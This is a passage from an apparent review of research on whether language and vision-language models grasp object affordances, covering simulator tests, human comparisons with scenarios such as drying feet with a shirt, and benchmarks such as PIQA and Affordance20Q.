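The researchers then gave vision-language models a view of the room and a description of the person, and asked whether the activity was possible. The small model Gemma 3 4B was right 59.8% of the time, and all its errors were impossible activities that it called possible. It apparently answered yes every time, which would mean that about 40% of the activities were impossible. On that estimate, Gemini 3 Flash approved nearly nine in ten of the impossible activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved a little over half.

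Asking about one action at a time, with the target object highlighted, helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro then approved only about 15% of the impossible activities, but it also rejected more than half of the possible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results barely changed.

These errors are the opposite of those in the study of small robots, where models were too cautious, probably because the questions took a different form. A model leaves things out when it has to produce its own list, but tends to approve when judging a plausible activity. A planner in a real kitchen has to both list options and judge them, so it could overlook a workable shirt and still send a wheelchair user through a gap that is too narrow.

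### Training models on simulated physical experience

Knowledge can also move from a simulated body back into a language model. In an early example, Xiang and colleagues trained a language model on text about what had happened in the VirtualHome simulator.

Maillard and colleagues use the simulator to supply the reward instead. They showed Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, a room with one object highlighted, described the person, and asked whether a single action was possible. The model earned 1 if its answer matched the geometry program's and 0 otherwise. Whether a wheelchair fits through a gap therefore depends on the gap's measured width, whereas a text game's rules could let it through any gap.

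Over 2,800 training steps, the model's accuracy on single actions rose from 70.4% to 75.3%. Accuracy alone is a weak measure, because Gemma 3 4B scored 74.8% with almost no ability to tell possible actions from impossible ones. The model's answers about single actions also combine into verdicts on whole activities, and the correlation between these verdicts and the geometry program's is a better measure. It rose from 0.17 to 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement), close to Gemini 3 Flash's 0.39.

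The reward covered reach, clearance, paths and lines of sight, which writers seldom describe in detail. It did not cover materials, so it could not teach a model that a cotton shirt soaks up water. The improvement was also largely limited to questions like those used in training. When the researchers asked the trained model about a whole activity instead of its separate actions, its accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 60.8% before training, and it wrongly approved as many impossible activities as before.

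## Comparisons with human judgements of unusual uses

The tests with robots and simulators mostly concerned ordinary uses of objects, but the dispute about learning from text is over novel uses. Psychologists have studied novel uses by giving people and language programs the same sentences describing them and comparing the results.

### A shirt, a pair of glasses and a towel

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios, each with a usual solution, a novel one that would work, and one that would not. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. In another, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water.

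They wrote the sentences so that a program using only word statistics would fail on them. The program, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), counts how often each of 92,409 terms occurs in each of 37,651 passages, then compresses each term's counts into a list of about 400 numbers. Terms from similar passages get similar lists, and a sentence's list is the average of its words' lists. The table compares LSA's similarity measures with students' ratings, averaged over the 18 scenarios.

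| Version | Example | Sentence and setting | Object and key word | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual use | towel | .43 | .25 | 6.10 |
| Novel use | shirt | .42 | .06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable use | glasses | .43 | .06 | 1.31 |

Similarity is 1 for identical patterns of use and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ratings run from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

The sentence scores mean little because the three versions differ by only a word or two, so their averages are nearly the same. Glenberg and Robertson noticed this and also compared the object directly with the key word in the sentence, such as "dry". LSA scored shirts and glasses as equally unrelated to drying, but the students easily told them apart.

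The experiment shows that people use something LSA does not measure. It does not show how often word statistics fail in general, because it was designed so that LSA would fail.

To rule out the possibility that glasses are simply a strange thing to mention, Glenberg and Robertson ran another experiment in which every object appeared both in a job that suited it and in one that did not. In one example, Kate is cleaning her kitchen and sticks her broom in the air to get gum off either a ceiling tile or a floor tile. In other versions, she kneels to scrape beer stains off one or the other. LSA gave the suitable and unsuitable sentences scores of .31 and .30, while students rated them 5.34 and 2.25.

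A third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table slopes because one leg is too short, and she sees a pile of hardcover books. Students who read this story nearly always took "She booked the leg" to mean that she put a book under the leg. Few gave the sentence that meaning when Lori had instead banged her leg while looking for a textbook.

Glenberg and Robertson concluded that readers connect words to real objects or memories of them, work out what actions the objects allow, and check whether those actions fit together. They also argued that a system of arbitrary symbols could not do this even in principle. A program with enough facts could infer that a matchbook is cardboard, that people recycle cardboard into newsprint, and that newsprint can cover a face. But almost any two things can be connected this way, so the program would need a way to recognise which connections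 are silly.

Curt Burgess, one of the developers of HAL, disputed Glenberg and Robertson's conclusions in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000), published in the same issue of the journal. The abstract of a talk, *High-Dimensional Memory Models*, describes word-statistics models as a first approximation to an embodied theory and a better starting point than elaborate theories with unspecified processes. Glenberg and Robertson admitted that their account did not yet explain how people derive affordances or fit them together.

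### Surprisal in GPT-3

Language models have improved enormously since LSA. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the 18 scenarios to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, and measured each model's surprisal at the object. Surprisal is a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

Suppose a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1/64 after "He used his", and gives "glasses" 1/1,024. Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal, so the surprisal is 6 bits for "shirt" and 10 for "glasses". A model that has learned from text what can dry a foot should assign lower surprisal to "shirt".

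GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its surprisal at "shirt" reflects that Erik needs something to get dry but not the later words "to dry his feet". Jones and colleagues therefore also averaged the surprisal over the object and the rest of the sentence, which captures how odd "to dry his feet" is after "He used his glasses". BERT and RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a blank, so Jones and colleagues had them fill in a blank in the complete sentence.

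On both measures, GPT-3's surprisal was higher for objects that would not work than for novel ones that would. BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference. RoBERTa, unlike GPT-3, distinguished towels from shirts. So RoBERTa's predictions reflected which object people usually mention with drying, while GPT-3's reflected which objects would work. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. The experiment had only 18 scenarios, though, so it could easily have missed a small difference in any of the models.

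GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, so its result is evidence that word statistics can, in principle, capture novel affordances. Jones and colleagues accept this, but they also asked whether GPT-3's predictions could explain how people judge the same sentences.

Usable ratings came from 123 students. Each student saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the shirt with the glasses directly. The students again rated usual uses above novel ones, and novel uses far above unworkable ones.

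Jones and colleagues found that, for the novel and unworkable uses, whether the object would work explained 34% of the variance in the ratings. The surprisal GPT-3 assigned to the object explained 13%, more than any other measure from the three models. Adding the workable-or-not label to a statistical model that already included surprisal significantly improved its predictions. The students' judgements therefore depended on something about the objects that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture.

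The missing part may be bodily experience. Jones and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers combined word statistics with people's ratings of how things look and feel, and reproduced the human ordering of towel, shirt and glasses. But Jones and colleagues say their own results would fit equally well if GPT-3 lacked innate concepts, deliberate reasoning or a working memory.

### What a partial explanation can prove

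In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) classify the result as a partial explanation. All five also worked on the 2022 study, so their classification is not independent. They recommend the same method for any experiment that uses sentences to study bodily experience or other knowledge that does not come from language. If surprisal accounts for the whole effect, word statistics are a competing explanation.

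Another of their examples also concerns physical knowledge. Most people who read "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke" take "it" to mean the vase. Across 30 such sentences, a statistical model using GPT-3's probabilities explained 40.7% of the variation in readers' answers, while one using people's ratings of physical plausibility explained 87.4%. Trott and colleagues consider a full explanation a fair standard because surprisal did fully account for several effects on the N400, a brain response to words. But the N400 depends heavily on how expected a word is, which is close to what surprisal measures.

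If a model trained on text fully explained the human judgements, this would show that text contains enough information to produce them, but people might still learn the same thing by handling objects. A failure would apply only to the models tested, though the case against text would be stronger if a wide range of models failed.

Noise also complicates the comparison between 34% and 13%. Suppose a language model's predictions perfectly tracked which objects would work, but its surprisal also varied with how common each word was and how the sentence was phrased. The workable-or-not label contains none of this variation, so it would still predict people's ratings better, and adding it would still improve the statistical model. Trott and colleagues reply that such quirks matter only if they differ systematically between the conditions. But random variation also weakens a predictor, and the experiment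 had only 18 scenarios to average it out. The gap therefore shows that GPT-3's word probabilities are a poor substitute for human judgement, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-3 had learned about shirts.

A model could score better than it should if the test material was in its training data. Glenberg and Robertson put their scenarios on a public website, and their paper includes the sentence about Erik and his shirt, so the training data of a model trained on web text may include both the sentences and the explanation of why one makes sense. Trott and colleagues recommend writing new sentences, or searching the training data where it is public. They also advise against using models trained on human feedback, because the people giving the feedback add their own knowledge of the world. Avoiding these models makes sense when testing what can be learned from text alone, but it excludes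 most of the models that people now use.

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest is an article in The Conversation by one researcher from each of the two studies. They report that GPT-3 preferred a stone to a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin to a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun to a sandwich wrapper for covering hair. GPT-4 got all three right. The researchers could not measure GPT-4's surprisal because its word probabilities were not available at the time. They suggest that it may have seen the questions before, or that its size or training on images may have helped.

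They then asked GPT-4 a new question, whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off, and it wrongly chose the cup. One error from a model released in 2023 is weak evidence about current models. But new questions of this kind are the right way to test for novel uses, and a convincing test would need hundreds of them.

### A boundary at the size of a body

Body size mattered little in the shirt experiment, since any adult could dry their feet with a shirt. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's judgements of what actions objects allow depend on their own body size. Participants saw pictures of 24 objects, from about 17 centimetres across to more than 50 metres, and said which ones allowed each of 14 actions, such as grasping or sitting. For each object, the researchers calculated the percentage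 of participants who accepted each action, then compared these 14 percentages between objects of similar size.

Objects of similar size generally afforded similar actions, but the similarity fell to about zero between objects averaging 77 centimetres and those averaging 146. People mostly grasped, held or threw objects below this boundary, and sat or stood on those above it.

The boundary could have fallen near human size by coincidence, so Feng and colleagues asked other participants to imagine being as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. The boundary moved down when participants imagined being cat-sized and seemed to move up when they imagined being elephant-sized, though the second shift was not statistically significant. People can therefore work out at least some affordances for a body they have never had.

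Feng and colleagues then gave the names of the objects to language models, running each model 20 times. Two versions of ChatGPT showed a dip in the same place as people, significant for GPT-4 (p = .046) and marginal for GPT-3.5 (p = .061). BERT and GPT-2 showed no dip. They conclude that language alone can produce the boundary. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 also trained on images, and GPT-3.5, which trained only on text, showed only a marginal dip.

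The actions were also ordinary. Writers often describe people grasping bottles and sitting on beds, so a model can learn the boundary without comparing any object with a body. Asking a model to answer for a cat or an elephant would be a harder test, since people rarely write about which furniture an animal of either size could lift.

### Rating words by smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using existing human ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others covered how closely people associate words with their senses and movements, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

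Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the human raters. For each model and type of question, they checked whether the model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's would. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six cases without a shortfall on the senses and movement.

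GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, were closer to people on questions related to vision. Xu and colleagues link this to the images, but these models also differed from the others in many other ways, including size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that language may itself carry a great deal of sensory information, which makes the two sources hard to separate.

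Further training can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and measured how closely it agreed with people about which words have similar links to the senses and movement. The correlation rose from .19 to .72 on English words. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to .58 on the English words, even though the Dutch ratings didn't cover movement. Agreement on movement alone rose from .11 to .35.

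This could mean that the model already held much of the information and needed to learn to express it on a rating scale. But the Dutch list may have included translations of the English words, and the ratings came from people with bodies. Training the model to answer questions about the senses instead of giving ratings helped much less. If the training had given it a general grasp of sensory experience, the form of the question should have mattered less.

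These ratings also don't directly measure whether someone knows what objects are for. A person can say how much they experience a shirt through their torso without considering whether it would dry their feet, and a model could get the first question wrong and the second right. The results are better evidence about knowledge that text conveys badly, such as how much a movement involves each part of the body. Newer models still differ from people on related tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap when 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts, though abstract concepts are very different from household objects.

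### People who have never seen, or never had hands

People who have lived without one kind of sensory or bodily experience offer a way to find out how much other sources can supply.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what sighted people and people blind from birth know about how animals look. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

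Colour was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly inferred appearance from facts such as what kind of animal it was. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird.

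Bedny's group later found the same contrast with everyday things. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. People seem to learn the reasons behind facts from conversation better than they learn isolated facts. This is encouraging for learning novel uses from text, since these depend on knowing why an object works.

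Brain scans are consistent with this. In a conference abstract, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe earlier studies in which blind and sighted people shared a representation of object colours in a region critical for language and abstract knowledge. The blind participants' visual cortex did not represent colour.

People born without hands provide a closer parallel to the question about tools. In most people, pictures of hands and pictures of tools activate overlapping areas of the visual part of the brain. In 2017 Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues scanned five people born without hands and found the usual overlap in four of them. They attributed it largely to inherited connections in the brain rather than to years of holding tools.

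So a person can develop this part of the usual response to tools without ever holding one in a hand, but the scans did not test what the participants knew about using particular tools. If inherited connections explain the result, it does not support learning from text, because a language model does not inherit a human brain.

All of these people have physical experience of objects. The people in Striem-Amit's study used tools with their feet, so they had felt a tool's weight and seen what happened when they moved it. Blind people pick up cups, feel that a towel is wet and learn a table's height by walking into it. Xu and colleagues (2025) note that touch and internal sensations can supply some of the knowledge that sighted people get from vision. Everyone in these studies also learned language from people who shared their surroundings and could correct them.

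People who lack a sense or limb are therefore like Harnad's reader, who had seen horses before reading about zebras. The evidence shows that language and inference can make up for a missing sense or limb in someone who already has other bodily experience. A text-only model has no bodily experience, although it has far more to read. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, and no study of people can show how much that much reading would teach someone who had never touched anything.

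## Tests of object knowledge in language and vision-language models

In most direct tests of object knowledge, a researcher names an object and asks what a person could do with it, or describes a job and asks which method would work. A model can often pass by recall, so researchers have gradually made recall less useful. They first asked about properties as well as uses, later put objects in odd positions, and in 2026 hid what the object was.

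### Matching objects with actions

*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) separates two kinds of knowledge that most tests mix together. The first links objects with actions, such as knowing that people wear boots and lace them up. The second links actions with properties, such as inferring that something is transparent because a friend looked through it, without knowing what it was. Paid workers labelled 1,024 objects in everyday photographs, choosing the actions that came to mind first and checking 50 properties such as "squishy". The researchers trained several models on some of the labels and tested them on other kinds of object.

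BERT did best at matching objects with actions, with an F1 score of .88 against a human expert's .80, but always giving the most common answer for each action scored .82. Matching actions with properties was far harder. Averaged over properties, BERT scored .25, random guessing .26 and the expert .67. This is probably because writers often mention objects together with verbs, but rarely state that a house must be bigger than the person who walks into it.

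Forbes and colleagues also found that BERT did no better on words that are common in written text, and concluded that only new designs, not more data, could give models this skill. That goes well beyond the evidence, because comparing common and rare words within one model does not show what a much larger model would learn from much more text. Three years later, in the experiment with the towel, shirt and glasses, GPT-3 could tell workable novel uses from unworkable ones. The size of the gap between BERT and the expert also depends on how the scores are calculated. With all the pairs pooled, BERT scored .37 and the expert .40, and the expert had judged only 50 pairs.

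PIQA (Bisk and colleagues, 2020) describes a physical goal and asks which of two ways to reach it is better, so guessing is right half the time. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports PIQA scores of 57% for FLAN-T5-XL and 74% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It also introduces a test that asks which of 15 actions a person could perform on an object in a particular sentence. The answer depends on the sentence, because a person can eat or roll the apple on a tree but not the apple in a logo. Three people new to the task got about 88% right.

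Among models that answered yes or no for each action, GPT-3.5 scored 41%, or 44% after five worked examples, and the best model reached 53% with both examples and pictures. Guessing scored 18%. The scoring rule probably explains part of these low scores. A possible action counted as correct only if the model rated it above every impossible one. A yes-or-no model rates every yes equally, so one mistaken yes cancels all its correct answers about the same object. Older models that give graded scores did better, and one reached 79% in combination with an image model. They also made errors that no person would make, such as one model's rating of sitting on table salt as its most likely use.

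Training on the Text2Afford questions raised Llama 3's PIQA score from 74% to 78%, so learning about affordances helped it a little with other physical problems. Quiz scores have risen since these models came out, though differences between tests make the rise hard to measure. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues gave newer models an object's name and asked them to pick its affordance from eight options. The models were right 55% to 76% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

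### Objects in unusual positions

A glass can roll, but only if it is lying on its side. The linguist James Pustejovsky uses the word "habitat" for the position or surroundings of an object that an action depends on. For *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy wrote 94 questions about affordances and 116 about habitats, and gave them to 16 models, most of them from 2022 to 2024. An affordance question might ask whether a cardboard box or a solid block can contain something, and a habitat question might ask which way the handle points when someone puts a knife in a glass. Two people answered all 210 questions and agreed on every one.

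Llama 3 70B got 77% of the affordance questions right, where guessing would get 32%. No model got more than 57% of the habitat questions right, where guessing would get 48%.

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's explanation is close to reporting bias. People write that chairs are for sitting on, but rarely that a chair has to be upright first, or that an overturned chair has its legs in the air. Pictures often made the answers worse, because collections of photographs also show most objects the usual way up. BLIP, an early vision-language model, linked a chair's legs with "downward" even when the chair in the photograph was upside down. LLaVA 1.6 34B, the best of the models given pictures, always failed 10 of the 15 questions about chains of positions. One of these questions is whether a mug's opening is blocked when the mug stands upside down on an overturned bowl.

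This weakness matters for novel uses, which often need an object in an unusual position. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy found that models had trouble with bowls and glasses used as scoops. To scoop flour with a glass, a person has to tip it sideways, and a model that associates glasses only with standing upright on tables is likely to miss this.

### Twenty questions about a hidden object

Jiang and colleagues designed a game in which a model can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about a hidden object and has one guess to pick its affordance from eight options. The 1,009 games use 454 manufactured objects and 59 affordances. A second model answers from a written description of the object and rejects questions about the object's use or about several properties at once. When the researchers checked 300 of its answers, 93.4% agreed with people's.

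In one of their games the hidden object is a knife and the answer is *pierce through*. Suppose that the other seven candidates are *store liquid*, *fold flat*, *bounce back*, *float on water*, *transmit light*, *sweep* and *ignite*. The numbers that follow are invented, but the method is the one Jiang and colleagues use to measure how much each question helps. They take ten typical objects for each affordance and count how many still fit all the answers so far. An affordance's share of the remaining objects is its current probability, b(a). The information gain of question t is

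IGₜ = Σ bₜ(a) · log₂(bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a))

with the sum running over the eight candidates.

Every candidate starts with a probability of 1/8. The player asks whether the object is made of metal, and the answer is yes. Suppose this leaves 16 of the 80 typical objects: eight that pierce, four that store liquid, two that fold flat, one that bounces back and one that floats. The probabilities become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the player has gained 1.125 bits. The player then asks whether the object has a pointed part. If only the eight piercing objects have one, a yes raises the probability of *pierce through* from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit, and the player can guess. The player would have gained nothing by asking whether the object is larger than a grain of rice, because all 16 are.

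The models were much less efficient. In the real knife game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the answers it needed after three questions but used all 20 before guessing correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough after five questions but guessed wrongly. Across all the games, the models gained useful information in the first five turns and very little after that.

| Player | Games solved (%) | Questions per solved game | Games solved with added rules (%) |
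|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible questions, chosen with the answer known | 100.0 | 2.5 | – |
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 17.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.8 | 16.9 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 14.5 | 31.3 |

The best of the 15 models scored 18 points below the average for five volunteers, who played 30% of the games. The volunteers also found the game hard, and after about ten questions they tended to guess among the two or three remaining affordances.

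Models did well when one property was enough to determine the answer. They solved 55% of games about conducting heat, where they only needed to know that the object is metal. They solved only 4% of games about sinking in water, which is worse than random guessing among the eight candidates. Whether an object sinks depends on its material, any hollow space inside it and whether the material soaks up water.

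Hiding an object's name does seem to keep models from recognizing it. Jiang and colleagues gave four models the records of games they had won and asked what the object was, and the models named it correctly less than 10% of the time. In 30 further games, the researchers changed a property so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making a blade soft. The models rarely chose the usual answer, though 30 games are too few for a precise estimate. But the game tests the link between properties and actions, a test BERT failed in 2019, and a model may have learned that link from text, for example that sharp, rigid things pierce.

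### What the added rules contributed

Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the models these links directly. They had a language model use facts from knowledge bases to write rules for when an object can be used for a given action. The rule for piercing accepts anything with a thin, pointed part made of rigid material, a tapered metal part, or a long metal cylinder. The last condition is broad enough to include a drainpipe. In each game, the player received the rules that matched its candidates.

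The rules raised the scores of all eight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by 4 to 15 points. They lowered the scores of most of the stronger models, including both DeepSeek models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules covered the correct affordance in only two thirds of games. Scores rose by an average of 17.7 points in those games and fell by an average of 25.0 points in the others.

Much of this was a hint effect, in which the mere presence of a rule drew guesses towards its candidate. The models chose a candidate that had a rule about 56% of the time without seeing the rules and about 85% of the time with them. The cleanest estimate of what the rules' content added comes from games where the correct answer and five of the seven wrong ones all had rules, which made the hint nearly useless. There the rules still added 12 points for the open models and 7.5 for the closed ones. The models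 therefore lacked some usable knowledge about properties and actions, and short written rules could supply part of it.

The 18-point gap applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025 and older than Claude Fable 5, which got full marks on the tidy-up game. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 still trail people.

### Whether pictures help

If models lack knowledge that writers leave out, pictures might supply it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares four vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. All 1,400 questions were in words, so both kinds of model could answer them. One question asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether a person's elbows are above or below the hips when they stand with their hands behind their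 back.

In each pair, training on pictures raised the score by 1.6 to 3.4 points, or 2.3 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model overall, with 69.0%, while Qwen-Max, a text-only model, scored 68.7% and people scored 86.0%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst on visual questions, even though vision was the only sense its training had covered. It scored 60.0% on them, while people scored 85.2%. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, it scored 91.6%, slightly above people's 88.0%. The hardest visual questions require mentally turning or folding a shape, such as working out which way the lower half of a 3 opens after a cut across the middle. Writers often compare how loud or rough things are, but they seldom describe what a shape looks like when turned. These questions test sensory and spatial knowledge rather than affordances, though finding a seat or fitting a pot into a microwave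 also takes spatial knowledge.

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested 18 vision-language models and 2,043 people on the same 40 unpublished photographs, using 15 tasks. Three of the tasks concerned affordances: listing what someone might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where one could sit down to rest.

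Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how much a model's responses resembled people's. They turned each response into a vector and calculated

HCD = (d − L) / (U − L)

where d is the typical distance between the model's responses and people's, L is how far one person's response usually lies from the average of the others, and U is the distance to expect from a response to a different photograph. A score of 0 means that a model is as close to people as they are to each other, and a score of 1 that it might as well have described another picture. If L were 0.30 and U were 0.80, a model at a distance of 0.39 would score 0.18.

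The models did worse on affordance tasks than on the other four groups of tasks, with an average score 0.18 higher (higher is worse). Better prompts made the models more human-like on questions about feelings, sensations and the future, but not on affordances. Newer models also did better on feelings and sensations. The estimated trend for affordances was towards improvement too, but it was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval only just included zero, so the result doesn't show that there was no progress.

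A high score also doesn't always mean the model is wrong. A model that suggested sitting on a sturdy low wall when most people chose the bench would look less human, though a person can sit on either. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured whether models mention the affordances that people mention. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez had the same problem with their humanoid robot, when models listed real uses missing from the answer key.

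### Explanations other than a missing body

Rosenberg and colleagues think understanding affordances may require experience of moving through three-dimensional space. They reached this view largely by ruling out other explanations, and they tested no model with a body for comparison. Several simpler explanations could account for at least part of the gaps.

The limits in Affordance20Q, like the scoring rule in Text2Afford, may have lowered some models' scores. Jiang and colleagues allowed each model 512 tokens per turn, a few hundred words, which may have cut off models such as GPT-5 that reason at length before answering. A game also ended in failure after three rejected questions in a row. GPT-5-mini lost 36% of its games this way, and excluding those games would raise its score from 22.8% to 35.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, would gain less than two points, so rejected questions explain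 little of the gap between it and people.

Missing answers can also distort results. An earlier version of *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) concluded that the uses a model lists for objects depend heavily on the role it is assigned, such as chef or security guard. Farzulla later found that 363 of one model's 3,213 answers were empty lists, most of them in the chef role. The analysis had treated each empty list as complete disagreement with every other answer. Farzulla withdrew the stronger interpretations in September 2026.

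Farzulla tested whether changing a model's role or rewording the question affected its answers more. For one model, rewording had the larger effect, and for the other the difference was too small to be sure of. A test that uses only one wording may therefore measure the effect of that wording as well as the model's knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues guarded against this by using three sets of prompts, and they found the affordance gap with all three. When six of the models were told that they were standing at the camera's position, their answers moved slightly closer to people's, mainly on where to sit.

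Affordance20Q requires a player to choose good questions as well as to know what an object's properties make possible. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that always asked the question that would narrow the eight candidates most, judging by the typical objects. It asked 4.6 questions on average and solved 51.2% of games, more than any language model, so some of the models' shortfall comes from asking poor questions. But MiniMax-M2.5 lost the knife game even though it already had the answers it needed, so at least some failures come from not drawing the right conclusion. Giving every model the answers to the same well-chosen questions and asking only for the final guess would separate these two kinds of failure.

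A model might also fail because it cannot work out a room's layout from a photograph. One of Rosenberg's colleagues wrote descriptions of the 40 scenes that included distances, such as an altar about 25 metres ahead and up two shallow stairs. For the walking and sitting tasks, 800 new participants who read only these descriptions gave answers close to those of people who had seen the photographs, with an average score of 0.11. Six models averaged 0.16 with the photographs and 0.22 with the descriptions. The models made less use of the layout information in the text than people did.

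Rosenberg and colleagues searched two collections of 12 million captions each for 40 words related to affordances. The words were only slightly rarer than a matched set of words about feelings, but the captions hardly ever used them to address a reader who might act. Sentences with "you" or "your" were more than 90 percentage points more common in WikiHow's how-to guides, partly because such guides address their readers while captions describe pictures. Captions were also slightly more likely than the guides to describe where things are, as in "path through the forest", without telling anyone to walk there. Vision-language models have usually read a great deal of ordinary text as well, so they may still have seen instructions. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the scarcity of such language in captions is the whole explanation.

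Extra training tests more directly whether data are missing. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions, its accuracy on the others rose from 58% to 79%. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of question. On the three hardest kinds of spatial question, the trained model still averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models, so if the missing knowledge can be put into words, brief training on questions and answers was not enough to teach it to them.
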